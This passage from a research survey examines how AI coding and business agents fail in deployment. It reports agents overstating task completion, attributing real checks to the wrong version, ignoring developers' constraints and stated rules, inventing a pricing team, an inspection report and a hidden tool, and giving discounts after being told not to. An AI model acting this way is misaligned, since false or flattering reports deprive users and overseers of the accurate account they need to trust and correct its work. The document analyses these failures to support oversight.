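Violated constraints make up 49.49% of the episodes on the command line and 32.26% in editors. Inaccurate self-reporting also makes up a larger share on the command line, at 26.66% against 20.36%. Faulty implementation makes up a larger share in editors, at 22.89% against 8.49%. When command-line agents caused damage, it affected something outside the project, such as a live deployment, in 7.82% of cases, compared with 1.60% for editor agents.

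Violated constraints were more common per session on the command line, but more common per developer message in editors. The published shares imply about 34 violated constraints per 100 command-line sessions and 28 per 100 editor sessions. Because command-line sessions contain more messages, their rate per 100 developer messages is lower, at roughly 2.5 compared with 4.3 in editors. Neither rate accounts for the amount of work done, and a single message to a command-line agent may assign an hour of work.

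The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so the comparison can't show that the command line itself causes violations. It does suggest that people who delegate large tasks should look first for ignored instructions and misreported results, since they will probably find more of these and less broken code.

### Why a rising share is not a rising rate

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. Violated constraints and inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of episodes, while the shares of wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty code shrank.

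False reports can make up a growing share of objections even as they become less frequent. Suppose 1,000 messages first produce 100 objections, 20 of them to false reports, and a year later 1,000 messages produce 50 objections, 15 of them to false reports. The share has risen from 20% to 30%, but the rate has fallen from 20 to 15 per 1,000 messages. The study doesn't include a rate over time for each symptom, so it can't show whether agents now misreport their work more or less often than in early 2025.

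Command-line sessions became more common towards the end of the period. They have a larger share of false reports, so the overall share would rise even if neither kind of agent had changed. Tang and colleagues therefore calculated the trends separately for each group. The growth in violated constraints remains in both. Inaccurate self-reporting also rises in both, but neither increase is statistically significant, so the shift to the command line could account for much of the overall rise.

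The same shift could explain part of the overall decline, because command-line sessions have fewer episodes per message and the study reports the decline only for both groups together. SWE-chat doesn't show a clear drop in friction either. In its April release, users pushed back in 41% of turns, and in the September version Baumann and colleagues put the figure at roughly 46% for Claude Code. Their measure is much broader than the study's, since it includes users supplying missing information, and the mix of projects changed between the two versions.

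Tang and colleagues suggest that the mix may be changing because tests can be used to reward correct code during training, while there is no equally simple way to measure whether a model respected a constraint or described its work honestly. Their data can't test this explanation.

### Rejected pull requests

Developers also object to an agent's work by rejecting it. On GitHub, a contributor submits a change as a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge into the code or reject. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026) examined more than 33,000 pull requests from five coding agents. Maintainers merged 71.48% of them, and the rate ranged from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for Codex.

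To find out why the others failed, the researchers sampled 600 that had not been merged and assigned a main reason to each of the 562 that were still accessible. The largest group, 228, had received no meaningful attention from a human reviewer. Another 142 duplicated existing work, and 99 failed the project's automated tests or builds. Reviewers called 15 incomplete, and the agent failed to follow a reviewer's instructions in only nine.

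Nine out of 562 is far below the 38.33% in the session logs, but the two figures measure different things. A maintainer sees the finished change but usually not the conversation that led to it, so they may not know that the agent ignored an instruction to keep the change minimal. The developer may also have corrected the agent several times before the pull request appeared. And a merged pull request can still lack something the developer asked for, if the tests pass and the reviewer doesn't notice the omission. Pull requests are therefore a poor place to look for silent omissions, and Ehsani and colleagues set out to explain rejections, not to find errors in accepted work.

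### What nobody objected to

The session logs have a similar gap, because developers can object only to errors they notice. A broken page or an unwanted file is easy to notice, but if an agent updates 11 of 12 settings and reports that it updated them all, the developer would have to count them to find the error. A study of objections therefore probably undercounts silent omissions more than the other two kinds of error in the invoice example.

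The filtering may also have removed real failures. Of the 13,778 records that the second pass rejected, 35.68% (roughly 4,900) claimed that the agent had not done something it was supposed to do. The model rejected these because the agent might have done the work outside the visible chat. That was reasonable, since many of the claims were probably false, but some may have been real omissions that the model could not confirm from the logs. Another 15% of the rejected records described unrequested actions that the developer had not objected to, which would include any invented standard that the developer accepted.

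Other research suggests that people often let unrequested work pass. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a set of controlled tests, compares what agents did with what the task allowed, so it doesn't rely on developers to object. On system tasks, agents left unrequested test and draft scripts in up to 79% of runs, depending on the model and the software around it. For *ParanoiaEval* (2026), developers judged runs in which an agent had added unnecessary safeguards. They liked these runs less than others but would still have accepted 38% of them as they were, and developers who accept a result have little reason to complain in the chat.

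Nobody has measured how often coding agents fail without the developer objecting. The closest figures come from ordinary chatbot conversations. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that the model judged to have failed, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Many of those conversations were a single question and answer, so the user had no later message in which to object. Among longer conversations, the share was 50%. These figures depend on a model's judgment of what counts as a failure, and in the coding logs a similar judgment was often wrong when no developer had complained. They are still a reason to expect many unnoticed errors in coding sessions, but they don't justify multiplying the 16,118 episodes by two or five to estimate the total.

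The worst sessions may also be missing. Entire publishes a session's log together with the code it produced, so if a developer gives up and discards everything, the log never reaches SWE-chat. Small coding mistakes that developers fix by hand are absent too. Violated constraints and overreach tend to provoke written complaints, which makes their shares look larger relative to errors that people quietly fix or never find. To count those errors, researchers have to compare an agent's report with the record of what it did.

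## Checking agents' reports against their own records

A researcher can use the trajectory to check each claim in a work report, even if the developer never complained. Yang and colleagues did this for sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real command-line coding sessions. They used one sample to identify the kinds of unfaithful claims agents make and another to estimate how often a report contains one.

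### 339 admitted errors and 435 sampled reports

To study the kinds of error, the researchers began with 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They traced the passages back to their transcripts and recovered the complete reports. They kept only the 395 claims that the user had challenged and where the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. For 56 of these, they could not tell from the records what state the work had been in, and so could not determine what was wrong with the claim. They based their categories on the other 339.

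The researchers used an agent's admission only to locate a disputed claim. An admission proves little by itself, as the PocketOS confession showed. Two of the researchers then compared each claim with the original request and the records of the work, and classified it independently. Their agreement averaged 0.757, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

These 339 claims can't show how often agents misreport, because the researchers chose them for being wrong. They also over-represent errors that a user could notice and an agent would concede. To measure frequency, Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random, whether or not a user had objected, and took one report from each session that had one. They set aside reports that fell outside the study's scope or could not be placed, which left 435. One researcher checked the claims in each report against the conversation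 and tool results that preceded it, and another verified the labels. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

### Four categories and eleven subtypes

The table breaks down the 339 admitted errors by subtype. A few claims fit more than one, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Category | Subtype | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misreported observations** | | **45** | **13.3%** |
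| | A number conflicts with the record or goes beyond it | 11 | 3.2% |
| | The agent misstates what it did or when | 13 | 3.8% |
| | The agent misstates the outcome of a check | 21 | 6.2% |
| **Misattributed evidence** | | **28** | **8.3%** |
| | Information comes from a different source | 3 | 0.9% |
| | Work or results belong to a different object | 13 | 3.8% |
| | Work or results belong to a different version | 12 | 3.5% |
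| **Overstated task success** | | **235** | **69.3%** |
| | A required part is missing or a fault remains | 110 | 32.4% |
| | The work fails under a condition it was said to handle | 71 | 20.9% |
| | An intermediate result is offered as proof that something works | 56 | 16.5% |
| **Faulty technical explanations** | | **42** | **12.4%** |
| | A possible cause is presented as established | 25 | 7.4% |
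| | A stated technical rule is wrong | 17 | 5.0% |

Drifting figures most closely match misreported numbers. Silent omissions fall mostly under missing parts, and invented standards are closest to wrong technical rules, though neither of the last two matches is exact.

### Wrong counts and misread checks

One agent reported that the number of pending to-dos had jumped from 6 to 14. It had correctly created four new to-do files, and the directory listing in its own records showed the right total of 10. Counting the new files twice would give 14, but the published account doesn't establish the cause.

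The user asked why the number had jumped. The agent listed the folder again, counted ten and corrected the file that tracked the project's state. The correction had to go through a pull request before it reached the user's copy.

In the sample, misread checks are about twice as common as wrong numbers. In one case, an agent ran Biome, a program that looks for errors and untidy formatting in code, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". That left one line, with 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and the agent reported "All clean." Biome can print the same line after listing problems, so the line showed only that the check had run and changed nothing. A later run found a formatting error. Most of the good news in the report was true, because the build and a check of the program's translations had both succeeded.

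Another agent listed seven places where it said it had added a tooltip, the short explanation that appears when a user points at something on the screen. For one of them, a button on a chart, it had loaded the tooltip's code but never attached the tooltip to the button. Someone who checked only by searching that file for the tooltip's name would have found a match and wrongly confirmed the claim.

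### Real results credited to the wrong thing

Evidence is misattributed when an agent attaches a real result to the wrong object or version. One agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy," but the healthy result in the records was for an older commit. When the agent checked later, the old process was still running and the new build had not started. The health check was accurate because the old version was healthy. A reader who relied on the report would have stopped watching the deployment before the fix was live.

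A similar confusion arose over a fix to a project's release process. The agent pushed the fix to a branch and said it was "already on that PR", meaning the pull request the user had in mind. That pull request had been merged more than an hour before the fix existed, so the fix was on the branch but not in the merged code, which went by the same name in conversation.

An agent can also edit the wrong part of the interface and report that it changed the right one. A user wanted a card that described an AI model to show the reason for an error directly, without a tooltip. The agent changed a similar-looking list on the settings page and reported that the card would now show the reason. The edited code looked plausible because the list and the card shared much of their design.

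These errors are hard to see in a report because the evidence is real. Someone who asks whether the health check passed will get a truthful yes, so it is more useful to look at the version number next to the result.

### Work that falls short of "done"

Overstated success accounts for most of the sample. The largest subtype is overstated completeness, in which the agent claims to have finished something although a required part is missing.

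In the dropdown case, the agent reported "All changes are in place" after updating one form but not the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries. The program still built without errors, because a build only checks that the code fits together, and the two leftover text boxes didn't prevent that.

The agent that reported "Done" after its code passed 225 tests had pushed that code to the wrong repository. The user's pull request came from a fork, a contributor's own copy of the repository, but the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent discovered its mistake only after a second push, using the expected branch name, also failed to update the pull request. The 225 tests could not have caught this because they checked the code, not where it was pushed.

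Both reports claimed that the whole job was done. If the first agent had written only that it had updated the form, its report would have contained no false claim, but the text boxes would still have been missing. Yang and colleagues count statements, so they catch an omission only when the report makes a false claim that hides it. The share of silent omissions in real reports may therefore be larger than the 32.4% suggests. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), which reports a controlled test, counts gaps that the agent fails to mention separately from explicit claims of full coverage.

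In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' final messages with the logs of 5,851 SWE-chat sessions and found that the messages mentioned about one action in eleven. Leaving out routine actions is reasonable, since readers don't need a list of every file the agent opened. But the share was much the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so readers can't judge from the amount of detail whether the work went well.

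The same study also compared reports with the plans agents had stated earlier. Reports generally didn't resemble the plan more than they resembled the work, but the further the work departed from the plan, the more the report leaned towards the plan. This could help explain overstated completeness, because an agent that planned four steps and carried out three might still describe four. The evidence is indirect. The researchers reduced plans, actions and reports to sequences of six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands, so they can't show that an agent copied a particular false sentence from its plan.

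The second subtype covers work that fails under a condition it was supposed to handle. An agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every serious security finding. But the page still requested 100 results, which overrode the new default. Another agent had to ensure that a database table got the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) however the table was created. Its code passed two tests, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But the code skipped the indexes whenever the table already had a certain kind of key, which the tests did not cover.

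In the third subtype, the agent treats an intermediate result as proof of a larger one. One agent rebuilt a plugin that had made OpenCode, a coding agent, hang on startup. In a test with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, the new plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user in its report that OpenCode should now start normally. The user tried it immediately, and it hung again.

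The word "should" makes that last report look cautious, and the agent did ask the user to try again. Yang and colleagues still counted the claim as unfaithful, because the agent also gave an assurance that the test could not support. The 19-millisecond result was accurate and worth reporting, but the agent also needed to tell the user that nobody had yet tried the plugin in OpenCode itself.

### Causes and rules that the records do not support

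When something breaks, an agent often explains why, and the explanation can be wrong even if the repair works. In one case, a program played no sound, and a delegated assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio. The final report stated as fact that the component produces a stream without audio data. The agent then wrote a replacement that built successfully, but a successful build is not evidence of what caused the silence. Bypassing the whole audio processing chain did restore the sound, but any of the chain's several parts could have been at fault.

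The case closest to an invented rule involves a program called Fractor, which normally prints a message when it finishes. The message was missing from one run, and the agent explained that Fractor doesn't print it in dry-run mode, in which a program shows what it would change without changing anything. The user then produced output from a dry run that included the message. The message really had been missing, but the rule the agent gave to explain it was false, so the cause was still unknown.

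A false rule like this can do more harm than a wrong count because it gives people a reason not to investigate. If Fractor never printed the message in a dry run, a missing message would be normal.

But this claim differs from the 5% tolerance in the invoice example. It was about how a program behaves, so running the program once could refute it, whereas only a company's policy can refute a claim about what the company requires. The study's category for wrong technical rules covers how tools and code work, and none of the study's other subtypes fits a made-up business requirement well. The category's 5.0% therefore doesn't show how often agents invent standards.

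### False claims and unsupported ones

The unfaithful claims include false and unsupported ones. The count of 14 to-dos was false, since the folder held ten. The audio diagnosis was unsupported, because nothing in the records singled out that component as the cause of the silence, though it could have been.

Whoever acts on the report needs to know whether a claim is false or only unsupported, because a false claim has to be corrected, often with some more work, while an unsupported one has to be checked and may turn out to be true.

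No report can cite evidence for everything, so Yang and colleagues don't call a claim unfaithful just because the agent didn't test it. In one of the sampled reports, an agent said that installing a project's software libraries had generated a file. The records showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. Another agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but its saved code directly contradicted this, loading more entries only when the user pressed a button.

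Evidence also has to apply to the time of the report. If an agent reports that a test passes and the test fails an hour later, the report may have been accurate when the agent wrote it. The researchers used later results only where they could link them to the same version and conditions, and otherwise left the claim unresolved.

Several of the subtypes include both false and unsupported claims, so the published shares don't show how many of the 339 were untrue. For the same reason, the 37.24% can't be read as the share of reports that contain a falsehood.

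### Why 37.24% is not a general rate

Of the 162 affected reports, 62 had one unfaithful claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Since 100 of them had more than one, a reader who finds one unfaithful claim has good reason to look for another.

The study doesn't give an error rate per claim, but the researchers tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. The published accuracy figures imply that about 480 of those claims, or roughly one in five, were unfaithful. The reports averaged nearly six claims each, so randomly distributed errors would probably have affected most of them. Most reports had none, which suggests that the errors cluster in some reports, perhaps the longest ones.

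Yang and colleagues describe the 37.24% as a finding about the reports they sampled and decline to extend it even to all of SWE-chat. One reason is that they took one report per session, so a report from a session with 20 of them was much less likely to be selected than the only report in a short session. The figure would be too low for reports in general if agents misreport more often late in long sessions, and too high if they misreport less often there.

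The count also leaves out some errors. All 435 reports stay in the denominator, including those with claims the researchers could not resolve, and the researchers may have overlooked other claims. But some overly harsh judgments could have survived, because a second person who checks existing labels may be less likely to disagree than one who starts from scratch.

SWE-chat also covers a narrow range of models. Tang and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models produced 94.9% of the SWE-chat responses they annotated, so the 37.24% may not hold for other models or for newer versions of Claude.

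Other counts from the same collection are very different. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Its instructions for spotting inflated completion cover claims that a task, file change, test or verification happened when the record shows that it did not. The Fractor rule and the audio diagnosis would probably not qualify, because neither agent claimed to have done something it hadn't. The 1.8% is also a share of sessions rather than reports. These differences probably account for much of the gap, though nobody has applied both definitions to the same reports to check.

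Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims, but gave up on publishing a reliable rate. They had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules could not classify. To test the model, they checked 99 of its decisions by hand. They found support for 36 of the claims, while the model found support for 66, including 37 that they rejected. The 99 were a deliberately mixed selection from the harder cases, so they don't provide an overall rate of false claims, but they show how much the result can depend on who does the checking.

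The 37.24% is still informative for someone who receives reports from a coding agent, because it comes from ordinary sessions and the researchers looked at the records instead of waiting for a complaint. Unfaithful claims were common enough in these sessions that checking only the suspicious reports would have made little sense. A company using a different agent, or doing a different kind of work, would have to check its own reports to find out how common unfaithful claims are.

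### What it takes to sort out a false claim

Yang and colleagues could also trace what happened after users challenged a claim in 286 cases, including some in which the researchers never settled exactly what was wrong. They counted only activity that dealt with the disputed claim, such as explaining it, correcting the report, finishing the missing work and checking the result.

| | Mean | Median | One case in ten exceeded about |
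|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Agent's tool calls | 35.19 | 19 | 86 |
| Recorded time in minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32 |

The means are well above the medians because a few cases took much longer than the rest. Half of all cases took less than six minutes of recorded time, so the median is closer to a typical case than the mean of nearly 13 minutes.

Recorded time is the time the agent spent responding and running commands. It leaves out the gaps before the user's next message, when the user may have been reading, testing or doing something else, so it does not measure human labour. It also includes work that would have been needed even if the agent had reported honestly. In the pull request case, somebody had to push the changes to the right repository anyway. The false "Done" added the time spent discovering that the changes were not there, which the study cannot separate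 from the rest.

Users also expressed dissatisfaction more often in these exchanges. A language model labelled the emotion in 849 of their messages, and the researchers reviewed the labels. Dissatisfaction appeared in 40.28%, compared with 17.90% of 849 messages from other SWE-chat sessions. Part of this difference is built into the comparison, because a user who challenges a claim is usually annoyed about it. When the researchers removed the first challenges, the share was still 30.71%.

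The false claims may not be the only reason users were dissatisfied. The software was often still broken, which would annoy people even if the report had been accurate, and the comparison messages did not come from sessions with similar faults. One user, who rebuilt a program, tried it again and found it "broken still," had cause to be dissatisfied with both the repair and the report.

Even in the disputed cases, just over half of the messages were neutral, and fewer than 1% were abusive. Many complaints were also useful. For example, the same user had specified which saved checkpoint still failed, so the agent knew exactly what to test next.

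### What coding projects can tell an accounts department

Only 11 of the 339 claims (3.2%) concerned a misreported quantity. This is a share of admitted errors in coding sessions, so it does not show how often agents misreport figures when compiling financial reports. The share depends on how often coding agents' reports contain a figure, how often the figure is wrong, and how often a user notices, and the study measures none of these separately. If coding agents rarely reported totals, misreported totals would be rare in the sample even if agents got half of them wrong.

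Wrong numbers also matter less in software than in finance. The four to-do files were useful whether or not the report counted them correctly, but in finance the number is often what the company asked for. Tumpati and colleagues count a balance sheet as correct only if the reported figures match the true ones to within 0.01. Their test also includes 230 sets of documents that contradict each other, for which the agent should flag the inconsistency and not produce a balance sheet. Filling in a plausible balance in those cases is a more serious mistake than miscounting to-do files.

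Operations work has more in common with the sessions in SWE-chat. According to Baumann and colleagues, 12.6% of users' prompts in the collection concern Git, the system that stores versions of code, about the same share as prompts asking for new code. Shell commands make up more than 45% of the agents' tool calls. The deployment and the misdirected push were operations failures in software projects, and either could also happen at a company that uses agents to release software or maintain servers.

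The kinds of mistake probably carry over to other work better than their frequencies do. An invoice agent could check this month's payments against last month's bank file and report that they match, which would be the same mistake as the "deployed and healthy" error. It could reconcile the invoices in one folder and report that the month is complete, even though the company keeps credit notes somewhere else. It could also treat a script finishing without an error as proof that the amounts are right. In each of these hypothetical cases, the agent has a real result but claims more than it shows. The questions that Yang and colleagues suggest for reviewing a report, such as whether the evidence belongs to the version in question, would apply to all three.

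How often such errors happen inside companies is an open question. Yang and colleagues say their findings have not been tested in enterprise development, where access controls, tools and release procedures differ. These controls could prevent some errors, for example by requiring the new version to respond before a deployment is marked complete. Private records could make other errors harder to find if the person who receives the report cannot see the trajectory.

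Some reports in the study also gave users a clue that something was wrong. The to-do error was discovered because the report showed the old count next to the new one, and the jump looked wrong. A manager who receives a single total of £482,300 has no earlier number to compare it with.

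## Agents running business operations: records from working firms

Coding transcripts usually cover one project for a few days. A business that records all its agents' work can follow them for months as they serve paying customers under a growing set of company rules. One unusually detailed account is *It's Not a Missing Rule*, a field report published in July 2026 by a Japanese calligraphy business. The thirty-year-old business is run by two people and sells personalised artwork. About a dozen AI agents, each with its own role, work on its website, data, security, customer relations and research, and a person directs and reviews them.

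### How the firm counted its failures

The agents remember nothing between sessions, so each session starts by loading the firm's rules, status files and reference documents into the agent's context. When an agent made a mistake, the firm therefore tended to write a new rule. For example, after an agent cited a nonexistent file path, the firm added an instruction to verify paths first. The rulebook grew for months before the firm checked whether missing rules were causing the failures.

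It had about 4,000 recorded conversations from February to July 2026, when its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8. Language models read these and extracted every case where something went wrong and the human or part of the system caught it. The first sweep covered 764 conversations that contained words typical of corrections. Because that filter could have skewed the result, a second sweep covered the remaining 3,302. The two sweeps found 1,913 failures in total, and about 22% of the conversations in the second sweep contained at least one.

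The models then sorted the failures by what had happened to the relevant rule.

| Where the failure lay | Meaning | First sweep (795 failures) | Second sweep (1,118 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule missing | The agent's context did not contain the rule or fact it needed | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Rule loaded without its context | The agent had the rule but not the background that shows when it applies | 7.3% | 5.4% |
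| Rule not recognised as applying | The agent had the rule and its background but did not connect them with the task | 78.9% | 79.2% |
| Rule recognised and overridden | The agent recognised the rule and did something else | 12.1% | 12.7% |

In about 91% of the failures, then, the agent had the relevant rule and its background in view.

These categories describe what happened to the rule, so they don't correspond one-to-one with invented standards, drifting figures and silent omissions. An agent that skips a required search and doesn't mention it has made a silent omission, whichever row the failure falls into. Most invented standards would count as missing rules, but a model reading the transcript has little reason to call the agent's guess a failure if no rule contradicts it. A long rulebook also makes the "missing" share smaller, because a reader who already knows what went wrong can often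 find some general rule that covers it.

### How reliable the labels are

The firm tested its labels and published mixed results. In a blind check of 141 failures, a stronger model moved about 9% of the "not recognised" cases to "overridden" and found too little evidence in the transcripts to classify another 13%. A separate sweep under stricter rules supported only a coarse division between failures that loading more knowledge would fix and failures that it would not. About 96% fell in the second group, with moderate agreement between raters (0.59 out of 1).

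The labelling models quoted evidence for their labels, but it fully supported them in only 44% of cases. When the firm ran the same prompt several weeks apart, the models' ability to detect failures differed by 30–50%. The split between unrecognised and overridden rules is therefore very uncertain. The small share of missing rules held up better, though it still depends on models' readings of transcripts.

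### Why the 91% doesn't show that written rules fail

The agents had nearly all the rules loaded nearly all the time, so most failures would occur with the relevant rule loaded even if rules worked well. Suppose a rule is relevant on 10,000 occasions and is loaded on 9,800 of them. If the agent fails 3% of the time with the rule and 9% without it, it will fail 294 times with the rule and 18 times without it. The rule cuts the risk of failure by two-thirds, yet 94% of the failures happen with the rule loaded.

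The 3% and 9% in this example come from the firm's own experiment, which replayed moments from real failures with a small, a mid-sized and a frontier model, with and without the relevant rule. Two blind raters judged whether the model made the mistake. Across the 192 replays, more capable models failed less often, but the improvement levelled off at the top. The frontier model failed in 9% of replays without the rule and 3% with it. If the firm divided the replays evenly, each combination of model and rule had 32, so failures fell from about three to one. The firm advises readers to trust only the direction of the results.

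It also concludes that upgrading to newer frontier models did not help, because the "not recognised" share was 79.0%, 78.6% and 79.5% over three generations. But this is a share of failures, so it can't show whether failures became rarer. The firm doesn't give the number of failures per conversation for each model, and its rulebook grew over the same period.

The figures do support the firm's decision to stop adding a rule after every mistake. If only a few per cent of the failures it catches come from a missing rule, the next rule will probably prevent few of them. The existing rules may still be preventing many failures.

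### Who caught 19 cases of repeated work

The firm's agents sometimes redid work that the team had already settled, such as researching a question the team had answered a month earlier, even though the written rules required them to search the existing documents first. The firm found 19 such cases. The human caught 14, gates (mechanical checks that can block an agent's action) caught five, and the written rules caught none.

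After publication, the firm added a correction. It had found the 19 cases by searching the human's messages for wording that signalled a correction, so it could not have counted any successes for the written rules. When an agent follows the rule, searches and finds the old answer, the human has nothing to correct. A gate's successes are easier to find because it leaves a log entry when it blocks something. The firm has since recorded cases in which a written rule worked unaided. It still prefers gates, saying that it cannot manage a mechanism it cannot audit.

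One of the firm's gates runs when an agent tries to save a new research document. It searches the existing documents and blocks the save until the agent names the earlier work. The gate caught a duplicate that a targeted manual search had missed, but only about one in eight of its interventions catches a real problem. Another gate stops agents from opening PDF files with a web tool that, when it could not read a file's text, made up the contents from the title. Written warnings about the tool had failed three times before the firm added this gate, which ended the problem.

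The firm also found that an agent sometimes kept using the old version of a fact after it had been corrected. In one case the firm had written the correction in three places, but the agent went by an outdated banner that was still in its context. A figure could return to an old value in the same way. The firm now deletes every copy of a refuted claim when it makes the correction.

The human caught 57–63% of the detected failures, and the firm treats this share as a measure of how autonomous its system is. But the share depends heavily on what gets recorded. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a laboratory team whose count of corrections includes errors that agents caught in their own work. Across three experiments, the human's catches of other participants' errors made up only 8–18% of all corrections, while the lead agent caught 41–48% of the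 errors, many of them its own. A low human share isn't necessarily good, because the share would also fall if the person stopped checking.

### A personal assistant whose tests kept passing

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) has a similar selection problem. It documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant system run by one person, with about 40 scheduled jobs. The system is not a business, but keeping it running is much like IT operations. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and in about 70% of cases a person spotted the problem by reading the system's output.

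In one incident, a logging fault put a web error page into stored data. A language model later read it and wrote an industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest. In another incident, a component could not find a file it needed and ran without its usual filter for five days. A related feature that should have recorded health scores never ran. The component logged the problem, but nobody read the log entry.

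The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, and they kept passing through most of the incidents. But Wu included an incident only if there was a period when every automated indicator showed normal operation, so the sample excludes failures that the tests caught immediately and makes the tests seem less effective than they were. Wu also reports that the governance checks had prevented none of 15 incidents reviewed in an audit, but the audit could not include incidents that the checks had prevented. Wu and an AI assistant classified the incidents without independent annotators, and the assistant drafted the paper under Wu's supervision.

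### Anthropic's office shop

The best-known attempt to have an agent run a business began in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which the company ran with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm. For about a month, an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop with a fridge and a self-checkout. It chose the stock, set prices, wrote to suppliers and answered customers on Slack. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

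Claudius made up facts that the business depended on. For a time it told customers to send payments to a nonexistent account on the payment app Venmo, and customers could not tell the account was fake just by looking at it. It also reported a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed it had visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address, to sign a contract.

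Claudius also set prices badly. Employees had started ordering metal cubes as a joke, and Claudius quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost, then sold them at a loss. It offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they were almost its only customers. After an employee questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

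Anthropic's *Project Vend* follow-up (December 2025) covers a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic added a customer database and changed the inventory system so that the agent, Claudius, could always see what it had paid for an item. It also told Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a product request. Claudius then gave more realistic quotes, with higher prices and longer waits, and weeks with a loss became rare.

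Anthropic counts the checking procedure among its most effective changes. It introduced the procedure through the agent's instructions, so a written rule may have worked here. The evidence is weak because the models, tools and prompts all changed, employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, and there was no second shop with the old set-up for comparison.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The two agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots. Both were ready to agree to an onion contract at a price fixed in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

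One of Cash's messages to Claudius appears to contain a drifting figure. It lists a revenue target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, but the gap should be $12,350.80. Anthropic reproduces the message to illustrate Cash's dramatic style and doesn't mention the $63.55 discrepancy. Cash may have combined figures from different times, but there is no explanation in the message.

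### An invented pricing team and inspection report

Andon Labs' other vending machines provide clear examples of invented standards. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. An Andon Labs employee asked one agent who made sure its prices were fair. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, described a pricing and finance team with four roles and claimed that at least two of them reviewed every price change. Neither the team nor the review process existed. When the employee asked for the team members' names, the agent gave four.

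In another case, an employee asked for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. The agent gave a link, an inspection date and a summary that mentioned minor wear on the cabinet hinges. It also said it had emailed the PDF. In its reasoning before this answer, the model had written that it didn't have the file and couldn't send email. This reasoning is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession because the model wrote it before giving the false answer, not in response to an accusation.

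A GPT-5 agent claimed to use a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart for a person to approve. When an employee doubted this, the agent insisted that the tool ran on a hidden server and gave the tool's name and a list of its inputs. Andon Labs says that practically all the deception it found involved making something up to please a customer. Its agents also gave discounts after being explicitly told not to.

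The setting makes such failures more likely than in an ordinary office. Customers tried to trick the agents, often several times a day at each site, and the questions about the pricing team and the inspection report were worded as if both existed. But auditors and managers also ask for documents they assume exist, and an agent that invents an inspection report could invent one for them too.

### A forgotten attendance policy and a tourism company's orders

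Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an initial budget of $100,000. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. For months, it gave warnings and arranged extra training for an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, as HRKatha (2026) also reported in August.

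The calligraphy firm would probably classify this as a missing rule, because the policy seems to have been stored but not loaded into Luna's context. The firm loads its rules at the start of every session, while Luna had to look for them. A business that stores its rules as Andon Labs does could therefore have a much larger share of missing rules than the firm's 0.6–2.8%.

Some of the agents' ordering mistakes were obvious to people on site. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on the shop floor. At a café in Stockholm, an Andon Labs agent ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen has no stove, according to a company account quoted by Willison (2026). The baristas put the agent's strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

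The most favourable figures come from a state-owned tourism company with more than 1,500 operational staff. *VIVID* (2026), which describes the agent system the company uses, reports that an earlier version processed 2,375 orders in three months with an observed error rate below 1%, or fewer than 24 orders. Three people still worked on order management and could step in while the agents worked. The rate covers final results, so it excludes errors that staff corrected before then. The calligraphy firm's 22% of conversations, by contrast, counts only failures that the human or the system caught, so a single firm could report both figures for the same work.

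## Controlled tests of what produces these errors

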